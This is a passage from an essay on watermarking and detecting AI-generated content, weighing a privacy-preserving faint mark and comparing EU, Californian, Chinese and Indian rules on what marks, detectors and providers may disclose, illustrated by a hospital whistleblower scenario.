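Researchers already estimate AI use in large collections of text by counting words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined nearly 1.2 million biomedical papers. They had a list of 379 words that became more common after ChatGPT appeared, and they used the trend from 2018 to 2022 to predict how often people would have used them without AI. The word "these", for example, appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with a predicted 33%. Even if AI put "these" in every abstract it touched, it must have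 touched at least

(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

of them. By combining many such words, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 89% of full papers showed signs of AI writing or editing by the end of 2025.

This method works on text from any model, and it can pick up AI writing that people have since edited. But it relies on a guess about how people would write today if AI didn't exist. Scientists may have started to copy or avoid words that AI uses unusually often.

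A related method compares a collection of texts with samples of AI writing, and its results depend on those samples. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) uses a version by Liang and colleagues and reports an error below 3.5% in earlier test cases. Yet Holzwarth and colleagues note that when Liang's group and another team each estimated AI use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, one got 18% and the other 35%. A low error on test cases evidently doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for real papers, whose authors may have used different models and prompts from those used to make the samples.

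A watermark replaces these guesses with a known rate, because the provider sets how often marked texts are green. But it counts only text from models that carry the mark. If 30% of essays came from a marked model and another 20% from an unmarked open model, the RGS estimate would be 30%. Using both methods on the same collection might therefore be more informative than using either alone.

Population estimates made by any method can also cast suspicion on individuals. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 85% of 2025 papers with a first author in South Korea showed signs of AI use, compared with 28% of those from the UK. A reviewer who knows those figures may suspect an author in South Korea before opening the paper. If the reviewer starts from 85%, a green RGS result would raise the probability of AI use only to about 90%, so nearly all the suspicion would come from the group's average.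 Local differential privacy limits what the mark on an author's own text reveals, but it doesn't prevent people from judging the author by the group.

### No verdict on a single text

The same limit that protects an author also prevents anyone from reliably attributing a single text. Under local differential privacy, no test of the mark can flag marked texts more than e^ε times as often as it flags the model's unmarked texts. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flagged one unmarked text in 100,000 would catch fewer than three marked texts in 100,000. VOW, by contrast, caught nearly all marked texts of 200 tokens at a similar error rate. RGS doesn't allow such a strict test, because it has only two colours. A teacher who accused every student with a green essay would catch about 82% of those who used the parallel sampler, but would also accuse half of those who didn't.

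Because the faint mark can't identify individual texts, it protects both the student who used AI to get around a language difficulty and the student who cheated. If the university found that 60% of its take-home essays came from AI, it could move the assessment into a supervised room, but it couldn't use the mark to decide whose grades to cancel. An editor couldn't use it to label an article, and the victim of a romance scam couldn't use it to show that a chatbot wrote the messages unless there were a great many of them. A provider could add an ordinary watermark to the same text for these purposes, but anyone with its key could then identify individual texts, and the faint mark would no longer protect anyone from whoever held the key.

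## What the law allows marks and detectors to disclose

EU law requires people to be able to tell AI output from other content, so a mark as faint as RGS, which only yields percentages for large groups, would probably not be enough for a provider with users in the European Union. Laws on marking also affect what a mark contains, what a detector may report and what the provider keeps. These rules are often separate, so a law can forbid a detector from naming someone whom the provider must name to the police.

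Suppose a hospital porter photographs patients lying on trolleys in a corridor. He uses an AI image editor to replace their faces with invented ones and sends the result anonymously to a journalist. The journalist runs it through the provider's detector. The hospital then complains that someone has breached patient confidentiality, and the police check the same picture.

### The EU's duty to mark

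Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, gave them the extra time, according to Cooley (2026), another law firm. Both deadlines have passed, and a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

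The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list face replacement among the changes that need a mark, but treat blurring a face as standard editing, which doesn't need one. If the porter had blurred the faces, EU law wouldn't have required a mark, though the provider could still have added one.

The guidelines say the duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". Providers shouldn't process information about the creator for marking or detection, and should delete any other personal data once the detection is done. They also don't have to record a file's full history. A provider can therefore comply without putting a name, an account number or a list of edits in the file.

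This casts doubt on watermarks that identify accounts. A number that the provider can match to an account is probably personal data in the provider's hands, even if it looks random to everyone else. A provider that wanted to include such a number would have to justify it by another purpose, such as preventing abuse, and find a legal basis for that under data protection law.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission's cover note of 20 July, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), said they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By early November, the Commission's web page hosting them, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

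### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with Article 50(2). It adds no duties to the Act, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, both found the code adequate in July, according to the Portuguese law firm Morais Leitão (2026). By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of it, and 103 had signed the part for providers (European Commission, 2026). Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

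*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, uses "will" in its measures for what signatories must do, and "encouraged" or "may" for what they can choose to do.

**Metadata.** The signed record in a picture must state whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The Code encourages providers to add the names of the system and the company, the time, and the type of edit. This more detailed record should leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. The provider must then follow data protection law, and the Code encourages putting the information in a separate field.

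Even the time of the edit could help the hospital find the porter, if it compared the time with its rota.

Providers that keep the optional fingerprints or logs must limit them to the output and respect the protection of journalists' sources. Users must be able to see the logging policy and control what the provider logs and how long it keeps the logs. The Code states that these rules do not create a general commitment to keep prompts.

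If the porter used that control to stop the logging, the provider's recognition system would have no copy of his picture to match. A man who makes sexual images of his colleagues could also stop the logging. But the limits cover logs that a provider keeps to recognise content. Its ordinary account records, such as a saved chat history, fall under general data protection law and could identify either man.

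**Access to detectors.** Detectors for pictures that the public may see must be open to the public. For free-form text, a signatory to the Code may restrict the watermark detector to verified experts. This restriction is hard to reconcile with the guidelines, under which detection should be available to anyone who may be exposed to the content, but the Commission's approval of the Code gives signatories some protection if they rely on it.

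The Code imposes the restriction because text detectors are less reliable and may mislead people. It doesn't mention authors' privacy. The restriction currently keeps a stranger from scanning the café owner's tax posts for a watermark, but it has to end once reliable detectors become the state of the art, when a scan would be more likely to expose her.

Signatories must also give police, regulators, the media and several other groups free access "without any restriction on the volume of requests". So a provider would seem to break the Code if it capped a police force's checks to prevent the force from scanning everything a person had written. A provider could probably require a case number for each check, since the Code calls for "appropriate access controls and safeguards" on expert use of text detectors. The Code doesn't specify what those safeguards are or who should review how the police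 use their access.

When the journalist uploads the porter's picture, the provider must treat it as privacy-sensitive and delete it as soon as the check finishes. The provider can keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time to protect the service from abuse. Those logs might show that somebody at the newspaper used the detector that morning, but they shouldn't contain the picture.

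The Code encourages providers to ask for only a derivative of the content that doesn't reveal what the content means. Oblivious detection would satisfy this, as would a detector that runs on the journalist's own computer. The guidelines go further and treat a provider's own detection service as a stopgap until there is a shared standard that protects privacy and lets detection run locally.

The journalist can also ask for a signed copy of the result, which contains a hash of the picture and the time of the check. This helps if somebody later accuses the newspaper of publishing a fake without checking. But if the police seized her computer, the signed copy would also prove that she had that exact file at that time.

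### When a mark contains more than it needs

One measure in the Code is in tension with the others. If a watermark or the metadata contains additional information, signatories "will incorporate such information into the detection results". The Code doesn't limit this duty to information about the AI system.

This causes no trouble for most of what the Code recommends. The journalist learns the name of the image editor and perhaps that it replaced some faces, which helps her without naming the porter.

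But suppose the porter had set the editor months earlier to put his name in every file, thinking only of his holiday photographs. Read literally, the Code requires the detector to show the journalist the porter's name, even if it is stored in a separate field, because the duty covers "the metadata" as a whole.

An encrypted account number in the watermark is harder to classify. The provider can decrypt it, so the information is arguably available, but displaying the decrypted number would let anyone link the porter's pictures, which the encryption was meant to prevent.

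Data protection law probably takes precedence. The Code requires all detection to comply with it, and a voluntary code couldn't override it. Together with the Commission's view that providers shouldn't process information about the creator, this suggests that a detector should report facts about the AI system but not about the creator. Bontcheva and colleagues don't state that rule. They encourage providers to show detailed results only to some users, but the reason they give is that the details might confuse the public. A sentence limiting the duty to information about the AI system and its edits would remove the conflict.

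### California's two kinds of data

California's law has made such a distinction from the start. The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), introduced as SB 942, requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated pictures, video and audio, and to offer the public a free detector. It requires neither for text, so it doesn't cover the student's essay.

The Act divided the information in a file into two types. System provenance data described the content's authenticity or the type of device, system or service that made it, and couldn't reasonably be associated with a particular user. Personal provenance data contained personal information, or unique details of a device, system or service that could reasonably be associated with a user. The detector had to report system data and withhold personal data. It would have shown the journalist the name and version of the image editor, but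 not the porter's account number.

A second bill, AB 853, amended the Act in October 2025. It postponed the Act's start from January to 2 August 2026 and excluded "information contained within a digital signature" from personal provenance data. It defined a digital signature as a cryptographic method that identifies the user or entity vouching for the information.

The exclusion makes sense for companies, since a signature is of little use if nobody may know who signed, but it applied to people as well. If the porter's software had signed the picture with a certificate in his name, the provider could have let its detector show that name. The Act wouldn't have required the provider to do so, because a name isn't system provenance data either.

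### What SB 1000 changed

That version is no longer in force. SB 1000 became law on 30 September 2026 as chapter 861 of the year's statutes, according to the news organisation CalMatters' legislative record (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026), a law firm's review of the session, confirms that the governor signed it. As an urgency statute, it took effect at once. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) explains that legislators had hoped to change the Act before it started to apply. Instead, the older text applied for about two months.

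SB 1000 removed the category of personal provenance data, along with the exclusion for signatures. The law now prohibits detectors from outputting any "personal information" they find anywhere in a file unless the person has expressly consented to including it. Before consenting, the person must see a plain notice of what the detector may show. The notice must also warn that the information can't be retracted from copies already in circulation.

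The committee's analysis listed the June version of the consent rule among "various minor adjustments". The rule could be a large improvement for someone like the documentary filmmaker, because she hasn't expressly consented to a setting she never opened. But the Act restricts what the provider's detector shows. It doesn't expressly forbid the provider to put her name in the file without consent, and anyone can read the file's metadata with a different program.

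The change may also have removed protection for some people. The Act uses the definition of personal information in California's consumer privacy law, which covers information about residents of the state. The deleted category also covered device or system details that could be linked to any "particular user". Read literally, the new ban doesn't protect someone in Manchester who uses a Californian image editor, although a court might well avoid that result.

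The new text loosens the rules on uploads in one respect and tightens them in others. Under the old text, a provider couldn't keep any submitted content for longer than necessary. The new text limits only personal information, whether it comes from the person using the detector or from the content, so a provider might be able to keep an uploaded picture of an empty corridor. But the new text also stops providers from using, selling or sharing personal information beyond what the Act strictly requires. It covers every publicly accessible generative AI system, whereas the old text covered only those with more than a million monthly users.

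Like the EU, California exempts small changes. Its list includes cropping, sharpening and colour changes but doesn't mention blurring faces. If the porter had blurred the patients' faces with a generative AI tool, California would apparently have required a mark where the EU doesn't.

Another new provision could expose a person's disability. Until 2029, the Act doesn't apply to AI systems designed mainly as assistive technology, meaning products that help disabled people. From 1 January 2029, the hidden disclosure must state whether the system is one of these. Because this describes the type of system, the detector would apparently have to report it too. If someone uses such a tool to make a video and posts it under her own name, a stranger could check the video and infer that she is probably disabled, even if the disclosure contained no personal information.

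### The unique identifier

California requires the hidden disclosure to contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and "a unique identifier". The Act doesn't specify what the identifier has to be unique to, and SB 1000 didn't change this.

It could be a new random number for each picture or, apparently, one number for the porter's whole account, which would link all his pictures.

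A detector should probably withhold the number whenever the provider can associate it with a user, because it then appears to be personal information. But the Act also requires the disclosure to comply with industry standards or be interoperable with them, so other software may be able to read the number anyway. The safest design is to give each picture a new number and either keep no record of who received it or delete that record soon afterward. The EU's Code requires no such identifier. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the Code's provider group as saying the two sets of rules are aligned. That is broadly true of the duty to mark, but a provider that follows only the EU's rules could leave out a number that California requires.

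The Act also lets a provider put a web link in the picture instead of the information itself. If the journalist opens the link, the website's operator can record her network address and which picture she was checking. The Act limits what a provider may collect from people who use its detector, but someone who follows a link from a file may not count as a user of the detector.

From 1 January 2027, large platforms must not knowingly strip system provenance data or digital signatures that follow widely adopted standards, as far as technically feasible. Under this rule, which SB 1000 didn't amend, a name inside a signature could survive an upload that would previously have removed it, but the platform could still delete a name stored elsewhere. Starting in 2028, camera makers' new devices must by default record the manufacturer, the device's name and version, and the time. The Act doesn't require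 a serial number or the owner's name.

### China: a content number and a verified user

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and the Measures took effect that September. Providers must put a hidden label in a file's metadata with a statement that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a content number. The Measures also encourage a watermark but don't require one.

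A platform that finds this label must tell its users that the content is AI-generated. It also adds its own name or code and a second content number to the metadata. If somebody posts the porter's picture, the picture may then carry two numbers, one pointing to the image editor's records and the other to the platform's.

Neither number has to contain a name, but an earlier set of rules requires providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. Those rules have applied since January 2023 and cover "deep synthesis", China's term for AI-generated and AI-altered media. Providers must also keep logs as other laws require and give the authorities technical and data support during inspections.

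Under the labelling Measures, a user can ask for a copy without the visible label, and the provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then log who received the copy and keep that log for at least six months. The hidden label stays in the file. If the porter asked for a cleaner-looking picture for the newspaper, the provider would have an extra record of him.

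The Measures don't require providers to offer the public a detector, nor do they restrict what a detector can disclose. The journalist could open the metadata and read the content number, but it would mean nothing to her. The police could expect help interpreting the number, because the Measures also direct providers to share label information to help combat crime.

### India: an identifier for the tool

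India's government amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026 to cover realistic synthetic pictures, video and audio. An intermediary that lets people make such content must label it visibly. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or a similar mark, including a unique identifier. It may not let users remove the label, metadata or mark.

The amendment is more specific than California's Act about the identifier's purpose, which is to identify the intermediary's "computer resource" that made or altered the content. A single number for the whole image editor seems enough for that. But the rules don't forbid a different number for each picture or account, and they don't specify what detectors should withhold.

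A private person may also be able to learn a user's name. Intermediaries must warn users that if they break the rules on synthetic content, the intermediary may disclose their identity to a victim who complains, in accordance with other applicable law. The porter replaced the patients' faces, so none of them is clearly a victim of the fake, and neither is the hospital, though it might be embarrassed.

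Under older parts of the same rules, an intermediary must keep a user's registration details for 180 days after the account closes. It must also answer a written order from an authorised government agency within 72 hours, including an order to verify somebody's identity. If the porter closed his account after sending the picture, an agency could therefore still obtain his details for at least 180 days. These duties apply to an AI company only if it counts as an intermediary, which is debatable when its own model produces the content.

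### What the police can get

If the police run the porter's picture through a public detector, they should get the same answer as the journalist. They will then know which company to approach, and the next step depends on what records that company has kept.

| Rules | What a check may show | What the provider keeps | How the police can get a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI editing and details of the system; probably nothing about the creator | No log required for marking; optional output logs; ordinary account records | An order under national law |
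| California | System data; personal information only with express consent | No log required by the Act, but perhaps a list that matches identifiers to accounts | A subpoena, warrant or other order |
| China | Whatever is in the metadata; no public detector required | Verified identity and logs, with at least six months for copies without a visible label | A demand under the provider's duty to assist |
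| India | The visible label and embedded data; no public detector required | Registration details until 180 days after the account closes | A written order, with 72 hours to answer |

In the EU and California, the limits on detectors don't block an order for account records. The European guidelines restrict what providers process for marking and detection, and leave criminal investigations to other laws. California's Act doesn't mention warrants. A provider could therefore give the police the porter's account number, name and email address after withholding the account number from the journalist.

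The rules on deletion give stronger protection, because a provider can't hand over what it no longer has. If a European provider deleted the journalist's upload after the check, an order for it would produce at most a traffic log. The porter gets the same protection only if the provider has kept neither his picture nor a list connecting the picture's identifier to his account. The EU and California marking rules don't require it to keep either. A signatory might log less because the Code mentions journalists' sources, but that mention doesn't give the journalist a right to block an order.

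Under the AI Act, AI systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt from the duty to mark their output. If the police sent the journalist a fake picture from a supposed second whistleblower, a detector might find nothing, and she could take that as a sign that the picture was real. The exemption covers only marking and gives the police no additional access to the porter's records.

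The comparison changes if the picture is a sexual fake of one of the nurses, because she wants to know who made it and a detector that identifies only the software is little help. India's rules may help her identify the user, and under China's rules a verified name is probably on record. In the EU or California, she would need help from a court or the police, and the provider would need to have kept records that the marking rules don't require.
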